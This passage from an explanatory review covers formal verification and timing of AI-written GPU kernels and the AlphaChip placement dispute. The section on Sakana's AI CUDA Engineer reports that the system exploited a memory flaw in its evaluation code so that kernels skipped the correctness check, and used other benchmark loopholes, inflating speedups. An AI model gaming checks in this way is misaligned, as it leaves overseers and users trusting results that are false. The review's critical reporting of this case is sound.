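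LARK rejected all 42 faulty kernels, each made by changing one detail in a correct kernel, such as a loop limit or a barrier.

Opus 5.5 used an average of 107 million input tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read, on the proof for each fused kernel. With proofs this expensive, a company could afford to prove the winner of a search but not every candidate.

The most practical test used ten kernels from open-source libraries, including vLLM and SGLang, which many companies use to run language models. LARK proved nine of them, but Zhang, Nie and colleagues first had to adapt the code, and in eight of the nine they changed what it does. Some changes are minor, such as using 32-bit array positions instead of 64-bit ones, but others are substantial. For example, the adapted version of one matrix multiplication kernel leaves out the step that unpacks weights from a compressed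 4-bit format. The proofs apply only to the adapted kernels, so they can't rule out a bug in the unpacking.

The tenth kernel computes softmax in llm.c, a compact open-source program for training language models. In its final pass, each thread reads a position in the output before writing its result there. Threads that have gone past the end of the row instead read the last position, while another thread may be writing to it. GLM 5.3 found a case in which thread 0 reads position 50,256 while thread 80 writes to it.

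This data race is real but harmless, because the kernel discards the value that thread 0 read. No test of the outputs would detect it. LARK rejects every race, even harmless ones, which spares engineers from judging each one but also blocks some kernels that work. After a one-line change that stops threads from reading past the end of the row, Opus 5.5 proved the kernel correct.

### What a proof over real numbers misses

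Volta and LARK treat the numbers in a kernel as exact real numbers, so a kernel can have a valid proof and still fail on actual hardware.

Volta proves the two softmax formulas equal, but they behave differently when x and y are both 100. The simple version computes e¹⁰⁰, which is about 2.7 × 10⁴³ and exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The machine therefore stores infinity, divides infinity by infinity and returns "not a number". The FlashAttention version subtracts 100 first and correctly returns 1/2. If a language model replaced the FlashAttention version with the simple one, the change would pass Volta's check.

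Proofs of this kind would also not detect the error in the variance shortcut that gave 0 instead of 0.67, because the two formulas are equal in exact arithmetic. They would also not detect the 16-bit running total that gets stuck at 2,048.

Driscoll and colleagues had good reason to use real numbers, since a checker that required identical results would reject most optimized kernels because of rounding. Provable worst-case limits on the rounding error of reordered sums are too large to be useful, so Zhang, Nie and colleagues leave rounding to an ordinary test on a GPU, with a stated tolerance. A kernel with a LARK proof still needs tests on well-chosen inputs, mainly for overflow and lost precision.

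Exact proofs can catch errors small enough to fall within a numerical test's tolerance. In *Tensor Algebra Equivalence Checker*, Taneja and St. John (2026) proved 16 optimized KernelBench kernels equivalent to their references and confirmed bugs in two others that had passed numerical tests. In one of the two, a constant with missing digits caused an error about 100 times smaller than a typical tolerance, though an error that small may not matter in practice.

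### Proofs about machine arithmetic

*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, October 2026) takes the stricter approach of requiring the kernel to match the reference in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. A language model writes a CUDA kernel, and a fixed program translates it into Lean. An automatic solver then tries to prove that the kernel matches the PyTorch operation. If the solver fails, a language model can work on the proof.

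Functions such as the exponential complicate these proofs because their last digits depend on the software library and the hardware. Browne and colleagues therefore treat the exponential as an unknown function. For example, the reference for sigmoid, a common operation in neural networks, is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). If the kernel applies the same function to −x and then does the same addition and division, its result must match the reference's, no matter what exp returns. When GPT-5.6 Terra used a faster, less accurate exponential in another kernel, the proof failed because that function was no longer the same as the one in the reference. The model switched back to the original function in the next round.

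This method also finds differences that don't exist for real numbers. Floating-point arithmetic has two zeros, +0 and −0. Claude Opus 5 wrote a ReLU step that replaced numbers below zero with 0 and left all other values unchanged. Since −0 is not below zero, the kernel returned −0 where the reference returned +0, and the proof failed. This rarely matters, although dividing 1 by the two zeros gives infinities with opposite signs. GPT-5.6 Terra introduced a more serious difference in softmax, where it failed all five attempts because it used a maximum function that ignores "not a number" values.

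The Lean proof models the kernel's threads as running in a fixed sequence, which is valid only if there are no data races. Browne and colleagues therefore use a second tool, VerCors, to check for races and invalid memory access. The language model annotates the code with the memory locations each thread may read or write, and VerCors tries to prove that the threads stay within these permissions and never conflict.

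They tested two models on 30 KernelBench problems that their translator could handle, with up to five attempts at each:

| Model | Proved equivalent | Proved safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 23 | 11 |

A safety proof can fail even when the kernel is safe. Opus 5's code for one matrix multiplication was safe from the start, but VerCors could not confirm this until the model added the array sizes to its annotations.

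The 30 out of 30 result is impressive, but the method avoids the rounding problem more than it solves it. A kernel passes only if its results match the reference exactly, and for matrix multiplication the reference includes the order of the additions, so any kernel that gains speed by changing that order is excluded. Browne and colleagues say they were not trying to produce fast kernels. Engineers verifying an optimized kernel still have to choose between a proof that ignores rounding and an exact-match requirement that may rule out the optimization.

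### What engineers still have to trust

A proof shows that a kernel matches a specification, but the specification can be wrong. In LARK, language models help write the Lean version of each PyTorch operation, and the developers test that version against PyTorch on random inputs. LARK therefore still relies partly on random testing, though people can examine one definition of softmax much more carefully than every new softmax kernel. Volta has a similar weakness because its reference is also a kernel and may contain bugs.

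The description of the GPU can also be wrong. LARK's developers compared their definition of each instruction with the behavior of a real GPU and found that they had defined one instruction as eˣ when it computes 2ˣ. Any proof about a kernel that used this instruction would have been about the wrong function. LARK also assumes unlimited memory, so it can't guarantee that a kernel never writes outside the memory the program has reserved. Volta does catch some errors of this kind. It rejected code in which 64 threads read an array of 48 numbers, even though the code ran without an error on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs.

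Finally, the compiler has to preserve what the proof established. NVIDIA's software translates PTX again before the GPU runs it, and a proof about CUDA code depends on even more translation steps. Browne and colleagues use the TorchLean library for their specifications, and its documentation, *GPU and CUDA Boundaries*, warns that Lean does not inspect the inside of a compiled CUDA kernel. They also have to trust the automatic solver and their own translator from CUDA to Lean. The djbsort verifier avoids most of the compiler problem by starting from the compiled code.

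There seems to be no public report of an AI laboratory requiring such a proof before deploying an AI-written kernel. Driscoll and colleagues list several companies and research groups that generate kernels with language models, and say that none provides formal guarantees.

The closest project is an ongoing effort to build formally verified tools for Trainium, Amazon's AI accelerator, which Anthropic and other companies use. *Toward a Formally Correct Simulator, Assembler, and Verifier* describes the work, which has produced about 200,000 lines of Lean code so far. The code includes a precise description of the chip's instructions and an assembler, which turns readable instructions into binary code. The part that translates structured programs into those instructions is still very short.

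## Measuring whether the new version is faster

A kernel that has been proved correct can still be slower than the one it replaces, so engineers also have to time it. A claim such as "twice as fast" means little unless they also report which version they compared it with, what work both versions did, what machine both ran on, and how much the timings varied from run to run.

The speedup from AlphaDev's sorting routines varied with the processor and the length of the array. With the new routines, LLVM's library sorted five 32-bit integers in 71% less time on an Intel Skylake processor and 61% less time on an ARMv8 processor. For an array of 262,144 integers on Skylake, it took 1% less time.

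### Program length as a proxy for speed

Timing is slow and noisy, so a search often uses a proxy metric, a quick measurement used in place of the quantity that matters. AlphaChip's search uses wire length, and AlphaDev used program length for its fixed-size sorts.

To check this proxy, Mankowitz and colleagues generated correct sorting programs of various lengths, timed them, and calculated the correlation between length and running time. A correlation of 1 means time rises with length in a straight line, and a negative correlation means longer programs tend to be faster.

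| Items | Fixed-size sort, no branches | Sort for up to this many items, with branches |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 0.98 | −0.68 |
| 6 | 0.99 | not reported |
| 7 | 0.98 | not reported |

A branch is a point where a program may jump to different code. The fixed-size programs have no branches, so every instruction runs and adds to the total time. A program that accepts one to five items must check how many there are and jump to the matching code, so many of its instructions may not run on a given input. The processor also predicts which way each branch will go and loses time when the prediction is wrong, so a longer program with fewer unpredictable branches can be faster. For the branching five-item sort, rewarding short programs could have led the search to slow ones.

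Instructions also take different amounts of time to run. On a competitive programming problem, AlphaDev's program had 29 instructions and the human-written one had 13, but AlphaDev's took 12% less time because it replaced multiplications with additions and subtractions.

For the branching sorts, Mankowitz and colleagues therefore based AlphaDev's reward on measured running time. For each measurement, they ran the program on 10,000 random inputs and counted processor cycles. They took 1,000 measurements across several machines and used the fifth percentile, the value that only 5% of the measurements fall below.

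Using such a low percentile assumes that most disturbances only add time. Suppose a program takes 100 microseconds when nothing interferes and 200 when another program interrupts it. If interruptions affect 20% of runs, the average is 120, and if they affect 30%, it is 130. The fifth percentile is 100 in both cases. But because the fifth percentile reflects speed on a nearly undisturbed machine, it could hide occasional long delays caused by the new program itself. This risk is small for sorting five numbers but larger for code that moves a lot of data.

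AlphaDev timed fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated and used a neural network to predict the running times of the rest. In the final comparison on 100 machines, its branching sorts for up to three, four and five items took 3.9%, 5.3% and 5.8% less time than the human versions. The 95% confidence intervals were narrow and did not overlap. When Mankowitz and colleagues rewarded shorter programs instead, AlphaDev cut the five-item program from 115 instructions to 63. That 45% reduction would have been a very misleading estimate of the speedup.

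### Why 70% and 1.7% are both true

The routines in LLVM are the fixed-size ones. Mankowitz and colleagues summarize their benefit as up to 70% for five items and roughly 1.7% for more than 250,000. The supplement to their paper gives results from the library's official benchmark for three processors and three types of number. Some of the changes in running time were:

| Items in array | Skylake, 32-bit integers | ARMv8, 32-bit integers | AMD Zen 2, 32-bit integers | Skylake, floating-point |
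|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −70.9% | −61.0% | −69.7% | −71.1% |
| 16 | −9.1% | −4.6% | −2.7% | +2.1% |
| 1,024 | −2.8% | −2.6% | −0.7% | +0.5% |
| 262,144 | −1.0% | −1.7% | No clear change | +1.2% |

Sorting a five-item array takes little work beyond the new routine, so almost all of the routine's speedup appears in the total time. With a long array, the library spends most of its time splitting it into smaller pieces, which the patch did not change. For integers on Skylake, the saving stays roughly constant, between 0.6 and 1.1 nanoseconds per item, but the total time per item rises from 10.5 nanoseconds in a 16-item array to 61.4 in the largest one, so the percentage saved shrinks.

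The 1.7% figure is still selective. It matches only one of the nine combinations of processor and number type, 32-bit integers on ARMv8. For the others, the new version took between 2.8% less time and 1.2% more. On Skylake, sorting floating-point arrays became slightly slower at five of the six sizes of 16 items or more, and Mankowitz and colleagues do not explain why. The old version would have been better for someone who mostly sorts such arrays on those machines.

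The baseline also affects how much of the speedup can be credited to AlphaDev. For four items, its program has 28 instructions, the same as the best human sorting network, so a shorter program can't explain why the library's four-item sort took 57% to 75% less time than before. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the improvements partly to branch-free code, which human-written sorting networks also provide. The 70% therefore fairly measures the library's gain on five items, but an engineer could probably have gotten much of it by translating a known network.

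Detecting a small difference in speed takes many measurements. Repeated timings on Skylake varied by as much as 13%, so a single pair of runs could not reliably detect a 1% change. The benchmark reports a p-value for each change, which is the probability of measuring a difference at least that large if the two versions were equally fast. Most of these p-values are below 0.001.

A low p-value doesn't show what caused the difference. The benchmark includes arrays with one item, where the sort has nothing to do. The times still changed by −7.4% to +4.0%, mostly with tiny p-values. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the slowdowns to noise in measuring such a short time. Another possible cause is that recompiling the library moved unrelated code in memory. Either way, a test that the change should not affect shows how large a spurious difference can be.

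### Timing errors on GPUs

GPUs change their clock speed as they run. *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026) puts the typical variation at 5% to 15% between measurements taken minutes or hours apart. An optimized kernel may use less power than the original, which lets the GPU run it at a higher clock speed and makes the code look better than it is. Fixing the clock at a speed the GPU can sustain under load prevents this.

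A GPU's clock speed can also drop when the GPU is idle. Agarwal and colleagues wrote their own timing loop, which waited for the GPU to finish each trial and left it idle before the next. The clock slowed down, a real speedup seemed to disappear, and they wrongly retracted their claim of a speedup. They now recommend using a benchmark's established timing function instead of writing a new one.

Repeating a kernel on the same data can make it look too fast, because the data may still be in the cache, a small fast memory, from the previous run. In a real model, other kernels may have replaced that data between runs. *Xe-Forge* (2026), which describes a kernel optimizer for Intel GPUs, overwrites a 256 MB block of memory before each timing to clear the cache. This is usually the fairer test, but it makes the kernel look too slow if the preceding operation in the real model leaves the data in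 the cache.

The first runs are often slow while the memory system warms up. *From Roofline to Ruggedness* (2026) reports that one memory measurement drifted by 43% during a sweep through matrix sizes in a fixed order. If a search tried tile sizes from smallest to largest, this drift could make large tiles look faster than they are. Testing the sizes in random order avoids the problem.

When kernels are very short, the time the CPU takes to launch them can make up most of the measured time. Suppose an operation uses four kernels, each with 2 microseconds of GPU work and a 10-microsecond launch, for a total of 48 microseconds. Combining them into one kernel with the same 8 microseconds of GPU work reduces the total to 18 microseconds, a 2.7-fold speedup with no reduction in GPU work. The gain is real if the production system also waits for each launch, but it would be small if the system prepares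 launches while the GPU is busy. *KernelFoundry* (2026) describes a related problem in the robust-kbench benchmark, whose timings of gradient calculations include significant PyTorch overhead as well as the kernel's running time.

*Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) follows a fairly careful procedure. It runs the old and new kernels back to back on identical inputs, with 20 warm-up calls and a cleared cache, and takes the median of 120 timings. It reports only ratios because it does not fix the clock speed. Running the kernels close together reduces the effect of slow temperature changes, but it may not remove the advantage a kernel gets from using less power.

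No other program must use the GPU during timing either, but the timing can be brief. In a typical workload that *KREX* (2026) measured, the timing loop took 0.22 seconds of a 2.6-second test, and startup and compilation took most of the rest.

### Weak baselines and skipped work

Even with accurate timing, a measured speedup can be misleading if the baseline is poor. Modern NVIDIA GPUs have special units for multiplying matrices, but PyTorch does not use them for 32-bit numbers in the mode KernelBench uses as its baseline. A setting called TF32 turns them on but makes multiplication slightly less precise. A language model can therefore appear to beat PyTorch just by calling NVIDIA's library with this setting on.

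Zhang and colleagues turned it on for the baseline too. On KernelBench's problems that combine several operations, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.67 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Their extra correctness tests then lowered the average only slightly, to 0.85. Across all problems, the two changes together lowered the average speedup from 1.43 to 0.88.

TF32 is the right baseline only for users who accept the lower precision. With 16-bit numbers, PyTorch already uses the special units by default, and GPT-5.5 reached 1.63 on the combined-operation problems. Kernels with an average below 1 can still be useful, because a company can keep PyTorch wherever it is faster. Even with the stricter baseline and tests, GPT-5.5 had a faster correct kernel for 53% of the problems. However, 28% of its correct kernels had higher peak memory use than PyTorch, which could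 make a large model run out of memory.

The hardware's limit is a baseline that doesn't depend on software. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA benchmark, calculates the shortest possible running time from the number of arithmetic operations, the amount of data to move, and the GPU's peak rates for each. A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches a stated software baseline and 1 if it reaches the hardware limit.

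Such a limit can also expose skipped work. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of updating a language model's 14.7 billion parameters during training. Reading each parameter and its gradient and writing the new value moves 6 bytes per parameter, or 88 GB in total. At about 1.5 TB per second, this takes 59 milliseconds, close to the 56 they measured. If a new kernel appeared to do the same update in 10 milliseconds, it would almost certainly be skipping part of the work.

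An optimization can legitimately skip work. One of GPT-5.6's fastest kernels multiplies two triangular matrices and writes only half of the output, because the other half is always zero. The PyTorch baseline computes the whole product and then sets that half to zero. The speedup is real, but a programmer who noticed the zeros could have written a faster baseline.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced a system in which language models write CUDA kernels and an evolutionary search improves them. The company claimed that its kernels ran common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower median speedup of 1.34× across KernelBench's 250 tasks. On the project's web page,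 Lange and colleagues list individual speedups as high as 381×.

Sakana had already discarded some early results because the system had reused answers from a previous PyTorch run. After the announcement, outsiders tested the published kernels and could not confirm the speedups. The Twitter user @main_horse helped show that the system had found a memory flaw in Sakana's evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The evaluation could therefore score a kernel as fast even if it had not done the required computation.

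Sakana apologized within days. The company acknowledged the flaw, said that the system could also exploit other weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks, and promised revised results. It also made its evaluation and timing code stricter. A corrected version of the paper describes the flaw and credits the user, but says that it affected only a small percentage of cases.

*EvoEngineer* (2025) retested Sakana's published kernels for the 100 single-operation tasks with KernelBench's public evaluation method. The median speedup was 0.82, down from the 1.13 Sakana reported, and the number of kernels at least as fast as PyTorch fell from 63 to 22. Sakana's original evaluation script was not public, so some of the drop may come from other differences between the tests. *EvoEngineer* also rebuilt the system from its description and ran it without the flaw. This version reached a median speedup of 1.10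 and was faster than PyTorch on 49 tasks, so the method did work, but the gains were much smaller than the headline claims.

Sakana's researchers later published their own evidence of how much the tasks themselves could distort results. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13x, which fell to 1.49x when they excluded the tasks with loopholes. In response, they built robust-kbench, which has several input configurations for each task and more than one timing method.

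### How much of the workload gets faster

In September 2026, Agarwal and colleagues rechecked each claimed speedup in a separate process, so that memory or settings left over from another test could not affect it. They timed the new kernel, ordinary PyTorch and compiled PyTorch in the same process, and counted a speedup only if the kernel beat the fastest baseline. GPT-5.6 achieved verified speedups on 22 of 56 problems, with a median speedup of 1.235. The new timing did not confirm three other apparent speedups.

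The researchers found ten errors in their own measurements over 19 experiments, two of which had hidden real speedups. They exposed four of the ten by running a known-good handwritten kernel through the whole test. This check takes little effort and helps guard against an evaluation that wrongly rejects good kernels.

To find out how much these kernels would help a real model, they then recorded where seven workloads spent their time. They separated the operations that a new kernel might improve from those for which they judged existing libraries already optimal.

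| Workload | Share of time a new kernel might improve | Projected time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Running a 70-billion-parameter language model | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Training a 14-billion-parameter language model | 16.1% | 2.4% |
| Training an image-recognition network | 55.3% | Not given |
| Running a recommendation model | 58.2% | 8.6% |

To project the saving for the recommendation model, they wrote 12 new test problems based on its operations. GPT-5.6 beat the baselines on five, or 41.7%, with a median speedup of 1.552. The projection multiplies the share of time by the success rate and by the time saved in each success:

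0.582 × 0.417 × (1 − 1/1.552) ≈ 8.6%.

The projections for language models are less reliable because they appear to use the same success rate and median speedup, which come from recommendation kernels. With the KernelBench success rate of 37% and median speedup of 1.235, the saving for the largest language model would be about 0.6%.

The larger uncertainty is whether the existing matrix multiplication and attention libraries are optimal. They take up 80% to 86% of the time when running the language models, so treating them as fixed rules out most of the possible gain. AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's matrix multiplication kernel by 23% on TPUs and an attention kernel by 32% on GPUs. These results don't show that NVIDIA's libraries can be improved as much, but they are a reason to treat the small projected gains as estimates for current kernel-writing methods.

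The general relationship between the speedup of one part and the speedup of the whole is called Amdahl's law. Suppose the old version takes one unit of time, and the new kernel makes a fraction f of that work s times as fast. The unchanged part still takes 1 − f, and the improved part now takes f/s. The overall speedup is therefore

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

In the recommendation model, a kernel that looks up and adds table entries takes 37.4% of the running time. Making it twice as fast would give an overall speedup of 1 / (0.626 + 0.187), or about 1.23.

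## Checking chip layouts before manufacture: AlphaChip

Engineers can't fix a chip's layout after manufacture, so they have to find any faults beforehand. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of TPU, so those layouts evidently passed the checks that come before manufacture. Researchers still disagree about whether AlphaChip produces better layouts than other methods.

### What a bad layout can break

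Designers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and computation cores. Each TPU block that Mirhoseini and colleagues describe contains up to a few hundred macros, which are large components such as memory arrays, and millions of standard cells, which are tiny logic gates. A file called the netlist lists which components connect to which. In floorplanning, designers choose where the large components go. AlphaChip does this for the macros inside a block.

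Moving a macro changes the length and path of the wires, which can make the chip fail even though the netlist, and therefore the logic, stays the same. AlphaEvolve's circuit change, by contrast, rewrote the logic.

If a chip's clock ticks every 1,000 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and a signal takes 1,050 to travel from one register to the next, the second register stores its value before the signal arrives. The chip then computes a wrong result even though its logic is correct. Engineers call this 50-picosecond shortfall negative slack. If two other paths in the same block miss by 20 and 10 picoseconds, the block's worst negative slack is 50 picoseconds and its total negative slack is 80.

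Longer wires also use more power, because the chip has to charge and discharge them. Each part of the chip has room for a limited number of wires. If a layout sends too many through the same area, a problem engineers call congestion, the routing software may find no legal path for some of them.

### How AlphaChip places a block

The method has six steps:

1. Commercial software turns the engineers' hardware code into a netlist.
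2. A clustering program groups the millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters.
3. The system divides the block's area into a grid, with about 30 rows and 30 columns on average.
4. A neural network places the macros one at a time, largest first. The system rules out any position where a macro would overlap another or pack the area too densely.
5. When all the macros are in place, a simple simulation places the clusters. It treats connections as springs that pull components together, and it pushes overlapping components apart.
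6. The system scores the layout and adjusts the network so that high-scoring placements become more likely.

The network receives nothing until the last macro is down. It then gets

reward = −wirelength − 0.01 × congestion − 0.01 × density.

All three terms are estimates. The system estimates a wire's length by adding the width and height of the smallest rectangle that contains all the points the wire has to connect. A wire joining the points (1, 1), (4, 3) and (2, 6) needs a rectangle 3 wide and 5 high, so its estimated length is 8. The published formula also adds 1 to each side and applies a correction for wires with many end points. To estimate congestion, the system assumes a simple route for every wire and averages the congestion in the most crowded 10% of grid cells. Density measures how tightly the components are packed.

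AlphaChip trains on other blocks before it works on a new one. For the main results in 2021, Mirhoseini and colleagues pre-trained the network on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours, then trained it on each new block for up to six hours.

### The proxy and the real measurement

The final quality of a layout depends on timing, power and area, which commercial design tools can measure far more accurately than the network's training reward can. But the tools may take up to 72 hours to evaluate one placement, and the network needs tens of thousands of placements to learn. The reward is therefore a proxy metric that ideally takes a few milliseconds to compute.

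It contains no timing analysis. Two wires of length 5 have the same total length as one of length 1 and one of length 9, but the signal on the wire of length 9 may arrive too late. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) lists other factors that affect placement quality, including power delivery, electrical characteristics and the empty margin around each macro.

Mirhoseini and colleagues therefore based their main comparison on measurements from a commercial tool instead of the reward. They fixed the macros where AlphaChip had put them, then used the tool to place the standard cells, plan approximate wire routes and measure the result. They did the same with macro placements from RePlAce, an academic program that treats components as mutually repelling electric charges. The third set of layouts came from the TPU's designers, who had spent months on them.

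The table shows on how many of the five test blocks AlphaChip did better or worse than each alternative. The remaining blocks were ties.

| Measure | Better than humans | Worse than humans | Better than RePlAce | Worse than RePlAce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst negative slack | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total negative slack | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Area | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Power | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wirelength | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
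| Horizontal congestion | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Vertical congestion | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

AlphaChip's layouts were mostly close to the human designers' in area, power and wirelength. On the second block, however, AlphaChip's layout used 16% less area, 12% less power and 6% less wire. The paper's abstract describes the layouts as "superior or comparable" to human ones in all key metrics. That is generous for total negative slack, since AlphaChip's total on the second block was 170 nanoseconds, worse than the humans' 98.

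Some of these differences don't matter, because timing and congestion only need to stay within limits. Mirhoseini and colleagues explain that later steps can't fix a layout whose worst negative slack is considerably above 150 picoseconds or whose congestion is above 1%. All the human and AlphaChip layouts were usable by this standard, but three of RePlAce's five were not.

In one of those three cases, the third block, RePlAce's layout had 9% less wire than AlphaChip's, but its worst negative slack was 193 picoseconds compared with 11. A search based only on total wirelength would have picked the unusable layout.

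The comparison has two weaknesses, both evident from the paper. First, the TPU team supplied the human figures and may have used a slightly different version of the commercial tool. Second, Mirhoseini and colleagues reported only the proxy measures for simulated annealing, an older method, and not timing or power. Annealing starts from some layout and tries random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps improvements and, early on, also accepts some changes for the worse so that it doesn't get stuck. In their tests, its layouts had 14.4% more estimated wirelength and 24.1% more congestion than AlphaChip's.

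### Signoff and tapeout

A placed block is still far from a finished chip. Engineers next build the network of wires that carries the clock signal and give every other wire an exact path. The software also resizes gates and adds others to fix slow signals. The finished layout then goes through signoff, the final checks before manufacture:

- Timing analysis covers every path, at different voltages and temperatures and with the variation expected from the factory.
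- Power analysis looks for places where the supply voltage would drop too far.
- Design-rule checks enforce the factory's requirements, such as the minimum space between two wires.
- A comparison with the netlist confirms that the drawn wires connect the right components.

The last of these checks protects the logic. If a mistake in the layout joined two wires that should be separate, this check would find it, whether a person or a program had placed the macros. Once the design passes, the company releases it for manufacture, a step called tapeout.

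Google says that for the first TPU to use AlphaChip, it automated placement up to the stage at which it took its 2021 measurements. It then sent the design to a third party for the clock network, detailed routing and further optimization. Mirhoseini and colleagues call this handoff standard practice. They don't report signoff results, how much the third party had to repair, or whether it moved any macros.

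Google also refined the neural network's layouts in that chip with simulated annealing, mainly to choose each macro's orientation. This shortened the wires by about 1%. Google later replaced that step with a simpler one that takes a few minutes.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) write in *That Chip Has Sailed*, a reply to critics, that they "had to work for a long time" before the TPU team trusted AlphaChip's layouts, even after those layouts measured better than human designers' layouts. The team had good reason to be slow, because good measurements on a few blocks are weak evidence about rare failures, and a failed tapeout is very expensive.

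Goldie and colleagues give these dates for later use:

| Chip | Date | Layouts by AlphaChip |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | August 2020 (tapeout) | 10 |
| TPU v5p | September 2021 (tapeout) | 15 |
| Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU | October 2022 (tapeout) | 25 |
| Axion, a general-purpose processor for data centres | March 2024 (adoption) | 7 |

The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reports that wires in AlphaChip's layouts were on average 3.2% shorter than in human layouts for the v5e and 6.2% shorter for Trillium. These averages may overstate AlphaChip's advantage. If they cover only the blocks for which the TPU team chose AlphaChip's layout, they leave out the blocks where humans did better. They also measure only wirelength, which AlphaChip optimizes directly, and Google DeepMind gives no comparable figures for timing or power.

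### Could outsiders repeat the result?

The main comparison in the 2021 paper used TPU blocks that Google keeps secret, so nobody outside the company could rerun it. Google released its code in January 2022 with one public test design, a small processor called Ariane. However, it supplied the proxy calculation and the placement of standard-cell clusters only as compiled programs, so outsiders couldn't read the source code for those parts.

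Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, including developers of RePlAce, reconstructed those parts and tested the method on public designs in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). Igor Markov, a specialist in chip design software, then compared their findings with those of an unpublished study by another group at Google. He concluded in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) that AlphaChip was slower and worse than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software.

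Goldie and colleagues reply that the code is fully open, since they supplied those two parts as programs anyone can run. They also point out that a second team at Google reproduced the 2021 results before the release. That is useful evidence that the code does what the paper describes, but it came from inside the company. *Updates Spark Uproar*, an article in Communications of the ACM, reports that Google did not provide results on public benchmarks when its reporter asked for them in 2024.

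Goldie and colleagues, in turn, say they asked the San Diego group more than ten times for the netlists behind its 2023 results and never received them.

Markov objected that the paper reported only five blocks, gave no statistics for measures that vary a lot between runs, and advertised a time of six hours that left out the 48 hours of pre-training. The pre-training time matters less if a company reuses the network. If one pre-training run had served all 25 Trillium blocks, it would have added about two hours to each. Goldie and colleagues reply that Markov offers no evidence for his suggestion of selective reporting, which is true, but their reply doesn't supply the missing statistics.

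Goldie and colleagues complain that Markov did not disclose that he co-wrote the unpublished study or that he held a senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing software. They add that a committee at Google had rejected the study because its data didn't support its claims. Markov's article also repeats fraud allegations from a lawsuit that a former Google researcher brought over being fired. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct and cite a sworn declaration that the researcher had admitted to suspicions but no evidence.

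In September 2023, *Nature* added an editor's note to the 2021 paper it had published, saying that the paper's performance claims "have been called into question". It removed the note a year later and published an addendum by the paper's authors. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor's message that there was "little that actually needs correcting". Markov replies that the addendum answered none of the main concerns, and adds that an article *Nature* had published to introduce the paper was retracted by its author. The removal of the note counts against the charge of misconduct. It is weak evidence about how AlphaChip compares with other software, because the addendum added results for only one more block, which was also secret.

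### Was the 2023 test fair?

Goldie and colleagues had more specific complaints about how the San Diego group had run AlphaChip. The group responded with new experiments in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues), a peer-reviewed paper accepted in December 2025. These experiments used the pre-trained network that Google had released in August 2024.

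| Google's complaint | 2023 test | Updated test |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Trained from scratch | Google's pre-trained network, and some pre-training of their own |
| Too little computing power | 26 programs collecting experience, 8 GPUs | 256 programs, 8 GPUs |
| Training stopped too early | 200 rounds | 400 rounds, with repeats when training failed |
| Outdated chip technology | 45 and 12 nanometres | 7 nanometres added |

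The 2021 paper had used 512 programs and 16 GPUs, so the updated test still had less hardware. Cheng and colleagues defend this with an earlier paper by Google's own researchers, which recommended eight GPUs and found that more collecting programs mainly save time. They also checked their set-up on Google's version of Ariane. They gave congestion and density a weight of 0.5 each, after Google engineers advised them to halve the code's default weight of 1 for density. The pre-trained network's score was

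0.092 + 0.5 × 0.829 + 0.5 × 0.509 = 0.761.

Lower is better, and Google's published run comes to 0.787 with the same weights. A faulty set-up is therefore unlikely to explain AlphaChip's results.

For the main comparison, they used three open-source designs with 133 to 324 macros, each in three chip technologies. They measured results after completing the clock network and detailed routing, so their evaluation went further than the 2021 paper's. The table shows how many of the nine cases each alternative won against AlphaChip with Google's pre-trained network, counted from their published results.

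| Alternative | Shorter wires | Lower power | Less total negative slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| RePlAce | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Commercial placer from Cadence | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Human experts | 7 | 8 | 9 |

AlphaChip's results were closest to those of annealing, which usually gave shorter wires and lower power. AlphaChip had better total timing in five cases (the paper's text says six). The human experts beat AlphaChip much more clearly, although they spent less than 12 hours on each design.

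AlphaChip also needed far more computing than the other methods. For one of the larger designs, Cheng and colleagues estimate that it used 21,507 CPU-hours, counting a GPU as ten CPUs. Annealing used 896 CPU-hours, and the commercial placer used fewer than three.

Google's addendum mentions production blocks with more than 500 macros, so Cheng and colleagues also tested a 532-macro design, made by joining four copies of Google's Ariane design. AlphaChip failed on this design when trained from scratch but succeeded when it started from Google's pre-trained network, which supports Google's view that pre-training matters. Annealing still got a slightly better score than the pre-trained AlphaChip (0.693 compared with 0.707, where lower is better) and took 10 hours instead of 189.

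Google also objected that the 2023 comparison included a version of a commercial placer released years after AlphaChip. Cheng and colleagues therefore tried the placer's 2019 version on the 7-nanometre Ariane. It produced wires 13% shorter than AlphaChip's, but its total negative slack was worse, at 129 nanoseconds compared with 105.

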